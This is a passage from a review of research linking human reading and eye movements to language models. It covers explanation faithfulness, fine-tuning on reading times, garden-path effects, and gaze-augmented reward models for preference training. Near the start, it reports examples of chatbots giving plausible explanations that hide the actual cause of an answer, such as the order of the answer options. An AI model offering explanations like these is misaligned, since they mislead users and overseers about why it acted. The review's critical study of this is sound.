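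Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. If the model was wrong, a plausible explanation makes the error harder to find.

Agarwal and colleagues make a similar argument about chatbots, which are trained on human writing and on people's ratings of their responses. Both kinds of training favour explanations that sound right. In one example, a model had to classify the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as plausible or implausible. It classified the sentence as plausible, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football and Silva is a skilled player. When researchers swapped the order of the two answer options, it classified the sentence as implausible, with the explanation that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Both explanations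 sound reasonable, but neither mentions the order of the options.

Agarwal and colleagues also imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict the risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation lists blood counts and serotonin levels, but its prediction depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The doctor accepts the prediction because the explanation fits medical knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful, but they don't measure this trade-off.

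A system can learn to match human gaze just as it can learn to win high ratings, even though readers are not judging the explanation when the tracker records them. Word length alone predicts fixation times so well that a program that always highlighted the longest words would match gaze well without ever running the model being explained.

### Sound strategies that people do not use

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model's real mechanism need not match what people already believe about the task, so judging explanations by how plausible people find them can unfairly penalize accurate ones. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the related objection that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy instead of the explanation's faithfulness.

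A faithful explanation can agree poorly with human gaze even when the model's method is sound. For example, how often a writer uses words such as "of", "by" and "upon" is a well-known clue to who wrote a text, but readers hardly look at these words. If a model identified authors this way, a faithful explanation would highlight the words that people skip.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. An explanation that made the move look like ordinary human play would have missed what was new about it.

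Hewitt and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because researchers like to find human-like things in models. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word for what such a unit tracks, as a reminder that it may differ systematically from human sentiment. They applied this idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the vectors for those words. One such word stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and researchers could use it in prompts to see what kind of response fits that concept.

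One objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap is likely to widen as machines surpass people. Another objection is that existing words are enough. They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in ordinary language, but say the description would be too cumbersome to use. This concession makes their claim weaker than the paper's title suggests. Language models also learn from human writing, so their concepts may be closer to ours than those of a program that learned a game by playing.

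Explanations of a model may be better judged by whether people can learn from them than by how closely they resemble human thinking. Researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Before the lessons, an explanation using these concepts would have agreed poorly with how the grandmasters thought, but they could still learn from it. Explanations therefore don't have to match how people already think to be understandable.

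### The measures of faithfulness disagree too

If agreement with people is the wrong test, the obvious alternative is to measure faithfulness directly by changing the input and watching the model. But there are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them:

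- Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words. The less the probability of the model's answer falls, the better the explanation.
- Comprehensiveness removes the highlighted words. The more the probability falls, the better.
- Infidelity applies to explanations that give each word a number. It measures how far these numbers are from the actual changes in the model's output when the input changes, so lower is better.

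They construct a model with four input features, which we can think of as four words, and three explanations of the same answer. With all four words, the answer has a probability of 1. The table rescales their numbers to probabilities:

| Highlighted words | Probability with only these words | Probability without these words | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.064 |
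| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.070 |

Words 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency because they keep the probability highest on their own. Words 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the probability most. The explanation that highlights words 1 and 2 scores best on infidelity because its numbers exactly match the effect of removing each word separately. The measures disagree because the words interact, so the effect of removing two together isn't the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the "Marlow" example, where the points add up, the name scores better than "dull" on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

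Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation means. A highlight could mean that the model needed the highlighted words to produce its output, or that those words alone would have been enough. These meanings require different tests, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with US credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for turning someone down. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that takes the difference between the rejected applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's, and divides it among the possible reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method assigns 2 points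 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Despite this disagreement, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are better tests of an explanation than agreement with human readers, because they check it against the model's responses. A comparison with gaze or rationales doesn't use those responses, so it would give an explanation that highlights "dull" the same score whether the classifier relied on "dull" or on "Marlow".

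The choice of test should still depend on how people interpret an explanation, because an explanation can be accurate in one sense but misleading in the sense its users understand. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be faithful to what people take them to mean. If users think the answer would have changed without the highlighted words, developers should test the highlight by removing those words. Researchers can find out what users think by asking them or by having them predict the model's next answer.

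## What changes when a model is trained to read like a person?

A language model's fit to reading times is normally a by-product of training on ordinary text. Researchers can also aim for a better fit directly by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. If the model then matches readers better, researchers can check what else has changed.

### Fine-tuning on reading times

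Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 so that surprisal would predict gaze durations better. Each step of the training works like this:

1. Take some words with known gaze durations and compute their surprisal with the current model.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the durations from surprisal, word length and word frequency.
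3. Measure the squared error that remains.
4. Adjust the model's parameters in the direction that makes this error smaller.

The last step is possible because a formula gives the best regression weights directly from the surprisals. Calculus can therefore trace how a small change to any parameter of the model would affect the remaining error. In symbols, the training maximises

$$J(\theta) = -\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(t_n - \beta^\top x_n(\theta)\big)^2 - \lambda\,D(\theta)$$

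Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $t_n$ for the gaze duration of word $n$, $x_n$ for the word's surprisal, length and frequency, and $\beta$ for the regression weights. $D$ is the average relative entropy between the original model's next-word probabilities and the new ones. $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, and it is zero in the main experiments.

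Take three words from "the city of Tupelo", with invented numbers and a regression that uses only surprisal:

| | city | of | Tupelo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration | 220 ms | 200 ms | 240 ms |
| Surprisal before training | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Predicted duration | 230 ms | 210 ms | 220 ms |
| Surprisal after training | 3 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Predicted duration | 220 ms | 200 ms | 240 ms |

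Before training, the mean squared error is (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200. Raising the surprisal of "Tupelo" to 5 bits reduces the error to zero. But the model now gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/4, and its perplexity on these words doubles from 4 to 8. Raising every surprisal in proportion would leave the error unchanged, because the regression would fit fewer milliseconds per bit.

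Kiegeland and colleagues trained on Dundee, Provo or ZuCo and tested on held-out text from each. The table shows the fit of surprisal to gaze duration in millinats per word, before training and at its best point during training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Small GPT-2 | Large GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Dundee | 7.8 → 11.1 | 6.3 → 9.8 |
| Dundee | ZuCo | 14.1 → 17.5 | 11.7 → 15.9 |
| Provo | Provo | 21.4 → 26.7 | 16.7 → 24.3 |
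| ZuCo | Provo | 21.4 → 21.8 | 16.7 → 17.1 |
| ZuCo | ZuCo | 14.1 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 21.2 |

The gains ranged from 2% to 81% and were usually largest when the training and test sentences came from the same corpus. They are somewhat inflated because they were measured at the point that did best on the test data. After training, the smallest model still fitted at least as well as the larger ones.

As in the example, better fit generally came with higher perplexity. The fine-tuned models also did slightly worse on BLiMP, the test of grammar, and on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a short narrative. Their writing became more repetitive. After training on Provo, the share of distinct words in the large model's text fell from 85% to 69%. With a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the share fell only to 77%, but fit also improved less.

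Earlier studies had found that larger models, which predict text better, fit reading times worse. Kiegeland and colleagues trained models to fit reading times better and found that they became worse at predicting text. But training a model for almost any goal other than predicting text tends to raise its perplexity, so this result doesn't prove that a model must predict text less well to predict it more like a person.

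### Sentences that lead readers astray

Surprisal fails most clearly on garden-path sentences, which suggest one interpretation and then rule it out. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm," most readers first think the girl is feeding a lamb, but at "remained" they have to work out that someone fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so researchers measure the slowdown by comparing reading times for the same words in the two versions.

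In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions in a self-paced reading experiment with 2,000 participants. In sentences of this type, people took over 300 ms longer to read the disambiguating word and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal for the same region was only about 4 bits higher. In ordinary text, each bit adds roughly 2 ms to reading time, so surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 ms, nearly 40 times too small.

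Either GPT-2's probabilities differ from the reader's, or the slowdown includes work that surprisal doesn't measure, such as going back to reanalyse the sentence. The probabilities could differ because the model keeps both interpretations of "fed" while a person keeps only one, in which case the model would give "remained" a much higher probability than the person would.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence. They varied how many analyses a network could keep at once, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer increased the predicted slowdown, but the slowdown remained far too small, even when they deleted every analysis that fitted the correct interpretation.

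### An existence proof

Fine-tuning gets much closer to matching the human slowdown on garden-path sentences. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (April 2026), Yoshida, Isono and colleagues applied the method of Kiegeland and colleagues to the garden-path sentences from the large benchmark. They fitted the regression only to words outside the difficult region, then used the same weights to predict reading times for all the words. The model could therefore match the slowdown only by raising surprisal at the difficult words. They also added a penalty to keep the regression weights close to their starting values, because without it the model had lowered surprisal on easy words, which made each bit of surprisal add more milliseconds to the predicted reading time.

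They held out one sentence pair of each type, trained on other pairs and repeated this 23 times. The training sentences never shared an ambiguous verb or a word from the difficult region with the test sentences. The table shows how much of the human slowdown the small GPT-2 predicted on the word after "remained":

| Sentence type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained … | 7% | 73% |
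| The girl found the lamb remained … | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained … | 15% | 73% |

The model had learned more than a list of difficult words, because its training carried over to other types of garden-path sentence. When the only garden-path sentences in its training were ones like "The girl fed the lamb remained", its predicted slowdown for the "found" type rose from 9.6 to 51.5 ms, roughly the full human slowdown. For the "attacked" type, it rose from 18.1 to 48.9 ms, about 40% of the human slowdown. Training on all three types also improved the fit to ordinary reading times in three other corpora, for every size of GPT-2.

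Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the models largely kept their general abilities. That is fair for grammar, where the small model's accuracy on BLiMP fell only from 82.1% to 80.3%. But its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, a substantial loss of about 0.6 bits per token. They compare the 80 with the 50,257 of a model that guesses at random, but any usable model would be far below that. They did not test the models on tasks such as answering questions.

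Yoshida and colleagues tested whether this kind of training could make surprisal imitate any slowdown, using a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People slow down more at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back. After training on such pairs, even the best model captured only 22% of the difference, and the fit to ordinary reading times usually got worse. So the method has limits, at least with this little data. The researchers still worry that if people are allowed to train a model however they like, some model will fit almost any reading data, and no experiment could refute surprisal theory.

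Their data also came only from self-paced reading, in which people can't look back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty in language comprehension*, Timkey and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the benchmark's sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Surprisal largely explained the slowdown when the eyes moved on to the next word, but not how often people looked back or how long they spent rereading.

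A self-paced reader who needs to rethink the sentence can only wait before pressing the button. Yoshida and colleagues' models may therefore have learned to include the time people spend on reanalysis in their surprisal values, without doing anything like reanalysis themselves. If so, they should overestimate reading times when the eyes simply move forward. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) offers another alternative to word surprisal, attributing the slowdown to changes in the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure, regardless of the particular words.

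### Teaching a model to predict eye movements

Another approach is to train the model to predict eye movements as a task in its own right. In *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to predict five measures for each word, including gaze duration and total reading time. They trained a separate model on the data of each of 12 GECO readers. They also trained the models on ten language tasks, such as judging grammaticality or sentiment, and combined the two kinds of training in several ways.

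The table gives the average task score, where 1 is perfect, and the correlation between last-layer attention and total reading time:

| Training | Task score | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Gaze first, then tasks | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Gaze and tasks in alternation | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Gaze first, then tasks in the top layers only | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Gaze first, then tasks in the output layer only | 0.50 | 0.29 |

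Alternating between gaze and task training preserved most of the model's performance on both. But no combination beat training on the tasks alone, so this study gives no reason to expect that learning to predict gaze improves a model's answers.

The correlations are also hard to interpret because Dini and colleagues ignored their sign. A layer that gave the least attention to the words people read longest would score as well as one that gave them the most. *The Role of Eye-Tracking Data in Encoder-Based Models* (Domenichelli, Dini and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on English and Italian readers, shows why this matters. After gaze training, a multilingual model paid less attention to punctuation but more to determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. Domenichelli and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected, because people often skip such words. They also ignored the sign of the correlation,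 so some of the apparent agreement could be negative correlation.

Both studies also measured the geometry of the embedding space, the space in which a model's vectors lie. Vectors can need fewer dimensions than the space has, just as points on a tabletop need only two coordinates in a three-dimensional room. RoBERTa's vectors contain 768 numbers each but needed only 297 dimensions before gaze training and 160 after. In the multilingual model's last layer, the number of dimensions needed for Italian words fell from about 650 to under 100.

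Dini and colleagues think this compression could help in building more efficient models. However, training on the tasks alone also reduced RoBERTa to about 185 dimensions on average, so compression isn't unique to training on gaze. Domenichelli and colleagues suggest that a model can predict reading measures without fine distinctions between words, so the compression may be a loss of detail. A model with fewer dimensions isn't necessarily easier to understand.

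### Longer fixations, more computation

In *Longer Fixations, More Computation*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2023) built recurrent networks that do more computation on words people look at longer. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time, updating a memory as it goes. The researchers divided this memory into 12 parts. The longer the fixation on a word, the more parts the network updated, from a few up to all 12. They used synthetic gaze data for the training text.

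The best ordinary network reached a perplexity of 76.0 on Wikipedia text. The new design did better, but the human fixation times contributed little:

| What decided how many parts to update | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 77.3 |
| Synthetic human gaze | 75.7 |
| Word frequency | 74.7 |
| Always all 12 parts | 72.9 |
| The network's own learned rule | 70.5 |

Updating everything for every word worked better than following human fixations. The rule that the network learned on its own somewhat resembled human reading, but Huang and colleagues note that a model predicting every next word needs to process the words people skip. They also tried real fixation times on a small set of sentiment-labeled sentences, and none of the networks did significantly better than the others.

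Gaze has been more useful for models of source code. *EyeMulator* reports that training with programmers' gaze improved results in all 36 combinations of model, task and data setting. *EyeLayer* (2026) reports better code summaries, with larger gains for smaller models. It attributes this difference to larger models having already learned where to direct their attention.

### Images: a guide works better than a script

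In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (November 2026), Sarch, Campbell and colleagues asked how closely a model should follow human gaze in image tasks. They recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. A large model then wrote worked solutions, tying each step of its reasoning to a point in the image. In some versions it had to write a step for every human fixation. In others it could choose among the fixations, or treat them as suggestions and add its own points.

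Sarch and colleagues trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on each set of solutions. They then gave most versions further training that mainly rewarded correct answers and used no gaze data. They measured how well the model's points matched human gaze in bits per fixation. Each bit doubles the probability given to the places people looked, compared with a uniform guess across the image.

| Use of gaze in the solutions | Accuracy | Match with gaze | Accuracy after further training | Match after further training |
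|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, but from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | | |

Using every fixation gave the closest match at first, but it was much less accurate than using a subset and no more accurate than using fixations from unrelated trials. People look twice at the same spot because they forget, and they look at things that turn out to be irrelevant. A model that has to justify every such look tends to repeat itself.

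Treating gaze as a flexible guide worked best, though after further training it was no more accurate than using no gaze. It also made the model's reasoning easier to check. The model's points landed on or near what it was describing 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.8% without gaze. This result is promising, but looking around an image differs from reading, so whether text would show a similar benefit needs a separate experiment.

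### Did people understand the trained models better?

None of these studies tested the fourth step of the argument for using reading times, that a closer match to human reading makes a model easier to understand or its output better suited to readers. Kiegeland and colleagues analysed the text that their models wrote but didn't give it to readers. Dini and colleagues hope that more human-like attention will make models more transparent, but they didn't ask anyone to interpret or predict a model's behaviour. Sarch and colleagues used two human raters, but only to check an automatic grader on 100 examples.

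A direct test would compare a fine-tuned model with the original. People could read some of each model's answers and then predict its answers to new questions, as in the studies of explanations. They could also read texts by both models and answer questions about the content. Measuring reading speed alone wouldn't be enough, because the fine-tuned models tend to repeat themselves, and repetitive text can be quick to read without being more informative.

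## Can eye movements improve the human feedback used to train models?

Developers usually train chatbots on people's choices between responses. A choice shows which response someone preferred, but not which words led to that preference. Some researchers hope that adding eye-movement data to this feedback would supply some of the missing detail.

### How a reward model learns from choices

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model then learns from these comparisons to score any response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, and training adjusts it to produce responses with higher scores. The reward model stands in for people because asking them about every response would be too slow and expensive.

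To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that gives the whole response a single score $r$. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.37 nats if the person chose A and 1.17 nats if they chose B. In the second case, training makes a larger correction, raising B's score and lowering A's. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the penalties, because the difference would still be 0.8.

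A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of new pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### GazeReward

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced GazeReward, a reward model that receives synthetic gaze along with the text. It works like this:

1. A predictor, already trained on eye-movement corpora, estimates fixation measures for the prompt and the response. It is frozen, so training the reward model doesn't change it.
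2. A small network turns the measures for each token into a vector as long as the reward model's own token vectors.
3. In the version called GazeConcat, these vectors go in front of the text's vectors, between two special markers. In GazeAdd, each one is added to the vector of the matching token.
4. The reward model scores the response and learns from human choices as usual.

The researchers tried two predictors, one that estimates only total reading time and another that also estimates first fixation duration, go-past time, the number of fixations and the proportion of readers who fixate each word.

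The predictors and the reward models split words into tokens differently, so GazeAdd has to transfer the predicted reading times from the predictor's tokens to the reward model's. In one example, a predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens with reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16 in its own units. The reward model splits the word into five tokens, and each gets a fifth of the total, or 6.58.

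The human choices came from two public datasets. In OASST1, volunteers ranked responses to the same prompt. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated responses, and the one rated more helpful counts as preferred. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The ranges cover three selections of predicted measures.

| Dataset | Base model | Text only | GazeConcat | GazeAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
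| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 69.0–70.2 | 68.9–70.2 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 69.3–71.5 | 68.3–69.5 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 67.6–71.0 | |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 58.5–61.1 | 59.6–62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 57.9–60.3 | 58.6–62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 56.0–58.7 | |

All 30 versions with gaze beat the text-only model, and half of the gains were statistically significant. The accuracy gains of "over 10%" cited in the paper's introduction are relative. The largest improvement, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is 9.1 percentage points.

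The test sets are small, with 416 pairs for OASST1 and 364 for HelpSteer2. With 416 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.2 points just from the choice of pairs, and repeating the training doesn't reduce that error. The 30 results also share two test sets and six baselines, so they are far from independent.

### What could produce the gain?

The predictor computes synthetic gaze from the same text that the reward model already receives. If one person prefers a short answer and another prefers a long one, the predicted fixation times are the same for both people. In symbols, if the gaze $g$ is a fixed function of the text, then

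$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text}, g) = P(\text{choice} \mid \text{text})$$

Synthetic gaze can therefore only make information in the text easier for the reward model to use, and it can't add information about the person who chose.

That could still be a real benefit. The predictor learned from human readers, whose data the reward model never saw. With only about 6,000 training pairs, a reward model might well profit from a ready-made estimate of which words slow people down. But the gain could also have other causes:

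- Reading times depend heavily on word length and frequency, so those two properties might help just as much as predicted gaze.
- The gaze vectors might make the length of a response easier to detect, and people often prefer longer responses.
- GazeConcat gives the model extra positions at which to compute, and both versions add a small trainable network with about half a million parameters.
- An additional input might simply make training on a small dataset more stable.

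Controls could separate these explanations, but the paper reports none with random or shuffled features. If shuffling the predicted times among the words of a response didn't change the accuracy, the gain wouldn't depend on which words people look at longest. If word length and frequency gave the same gain, the predictor would be unnecessary. Random numbers are also worth testing, since they did almost as well as synthetic gaze in the recurrent networks that updated more of their memory on words with longer fixations.

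Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested the models trained on OASST1 on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 58.4% for Llama 3 Instruct, from 50.9% to 58.5% for the other Llama model, and from 41.2% to 60.5% for Mistral, a relative gain of more than 40% that the paper highlights.

However, the text-only models scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing. With so many pairs, Mistral's 41.2% is too low to be chance, so the model must have learned something that was misleading on this test. Reversing its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 58.8%, almost as high as with gaze. The researchers attribute the weak baselines to small base models and little training data. Gaze may have prevented a harmful shortcut, but an improvement over such a baseline is weak evidence that gaze would help a competent reward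 model.

### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

Readers also take in some text around the word they fixate. In English, they get useful information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, used this finding in an extension of GazeReward. They spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with a weight that falls with distance $d$:

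$$k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The width $\sigma$ can differ between left and right, and the reward model learns both widths during training. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that "film" in "The film dragged on" has a predicted reading time of 240 ms, with a width of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The weights are 0.61 for "The", 1 for "film", 0.88 for "dragged" and 0.61 for "on". Scaled to total 240 ms, they give the four words 47, 78, 68 and 47 ms. The model spreads every other word's reading time in the same way, then adds up what each word receives.

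The table shows accuracy on OASST1 in per cent, with the standard deviation over six training runs:

| Base model and method | Gaze not spread | Gaze spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.4 ± 3.9 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 74.8 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 1.2 |

The baseline is GazeReward without spreading, not a text-only model, so these results don't show how much gaze itself contributes. The GazeConcat baselines also varied a lot between runs, and a few poor runs may have lowered their averages. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading makes training more stable because it smooths out errors in individual predictions. Smoothing might stabilize training with any noisy input, whether or not it came from a model of human reading.

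Matching the shape of human vision seems to matter little. With Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat, a learned spread reached 74.8% when its left and right widths could differ and 74.2% when they had to be equal. A fixed spread four times as wide on the right reached only 71.5%. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of human vision. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pairs in that dataset contrast less clearly and so gave the model less to learn from.

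On UltraFeedback, a dataset about eight times the size of OASST1's English pairs, spreading raised accuracy from 65.7% to 74.2%. There is no text-only baseline for comparison, so it is unclear whether gaze still helps when there is more human feedback to learn from.

### Giving each word a share of the reward

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model or cheaper training. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested for these benefits with two methods. The first used a GazeReward model to score the language model's responses. The second kept an ordinary reward model and used synthetic gaze to divide its score among the tokens.

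Normally, a response of 200 tokens receives one score, and training has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. The second method gives token $i$ a share that depends on its predicted total reading time $t_i$:

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

Here $R$ is the score of the whole response. If three tokens have predicted times of 2, 0 and 1 in the predictor's units and the response scores 2, the tokens receive 1.33, 0.18 and 0.49.

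The table shows how many training steps the language model needed before it stopped improving, and how much its score had risen by then. A separate reward model produced the final scores, so that no method was scored with the reward model it had used in training.

| Method | Steps, OpenLLaMA 7B | Final score | Steps, Mistral 7B | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 41.4 | 1.09 | 53.4 | 1.21 |
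| Gaze in the reward model | 28.3 | 1.19 | 29.2 | 1.10 |
| Gaze divides the score | 22.3 | 1.22 | 30.6 | 1.16 |

Using gaze made training about 1.5 to 1.9 times faster with one algorithm and about 1.3 times faster with another. The final scores were similar, given the variation between runs. The gaze predictors are tiny compared with the language models, so running them takes little compute. But no people judged the final responses, and the separate reward model matches human choices on only about 69% of pairs in one of the two datasets.

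The speed-up may not depend on human reading. Galliamov and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues sped up training in 2024 by dividing the score among tokens according to the reward model's own attention, which needs no gaze data. The new study didn't compare gaze with that method, or with dividing the score evenly or at random. Any of these might have worked just as well, because they all give the language model feedback on every token.

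Predicted gaze is also a questionable guide to which words account for a response's score. It was highest for nouns and verbs and very low for words such as "to" and "the". If a chatbot writes "This bridge is not safe for agricultural machinery" about a bridge that is safe, the mistake is "not", but weighting by predicted gaze would probably attribute most of the low score to the longer words.

Gaze can also enter preference training without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on preference pairs. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) adds to its objective a term that measures how far the model's representation of a sentence is from one based on readers' gaze. Using human and synthetic gaze, this method improved the model's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical, a much narrower task than choosing the more helpful of two responses.

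### Real readers choosing between responses

Recorded gaze, unlike synthetic gaze, can contain information about the person choosing between responses. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and rated pairs of OASST1 responses and chose the better one. The researchers divided the 360 prompts into eight sets, each with three readers. Each reader judged 30 pairs and could skip prompts they didn't know enough about.

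People spent more time per word on rejected responses. The table gives the average difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs. Positive numbers mean higher values for the rejected response. The last two columns include only pairs on which all three readers agreed.

| Measure | Real gaze, all pairs | Synthetic gaze, all pairs | Real gaze, unanimous | Synthetic gaze, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
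| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

All the differences were significant in real gaze. In synthetic gaze, only total reading time and first fixation duration differed significantly, and no measure did in the unanimous pairs. The synthetic values came from the five-measure predictor that GazeReward also used. The predictor largely missed the extra fixations on rejected responses, but it reproduced the difference in first fixation duration, which depends less on the reader's judgement because it reflects early word recognition.

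Even the real differences are small. If they are roughly bell-shaped, a value of 0.20 means the rejected response took longer per word in just under six in ten pairs. Preferred responses also had more words, and people may skim longer texts. But word length doesn't explain the result, because preferred responses had slightly longer words on average, which should have slowed reading.

A bigger problem is that the analysis often counts a response as rejected when the person whose eyes were recorded preferred it. The researchers sorted the responses by the original volunteers' rankings, because developers would use those labels for training. The people in the eye-tracking study agreed with those rankings in only 58% of trials, when chance would give 50%. Sorting by each reader's own choice would better test whether gaze reveals a personal preference.

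The study also compared gaze with the attention of several models. As in earlier work, encoders such as BERT matched gaze better than decoders. Training on human preferences didn't improve the match. The original Llama 3.1 generally matched gaze better than its instruction-tuned version or a reward model built on it. Reward models matched gaze better when they received the prompt along with the response, as the readers had. The abstract reports stronger correlations for preferred responses, but some BERT models showed the reverse.

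### Understanding, ease or appeal?

Slower reading doesn't always go with a worse response. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 38 students as they read pairs of short texts by language models and rated which was better. The students' ratings agreed with existing preference labels 80% of the time, much more often than in OASST-ETC. Eye movements and surprisal together predicted a text's quality better than surprisal alone.

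Texts with the best label tended to have more backward saccades and more viewing time per pixel, yet less total fixation time. He and colleagues had expected more backward saccades, as a possible sign of deeper processing, but less viewing time per pixel, on the theory that good writing is easy to read. Some of these patterns may be due to the particular texts used, since there were only 39 and total fixation time also depends on a text's length.

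Gaze can carry some information about preference for text, and *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports a link for AI-generated images too. But people may prefer a response because it is more accurate, easier to read or just more appealing, and gaze doesn't show which reason applies. Even for comprehension, adding real eye movements to a model's text input improves its predictions by at most about three points.

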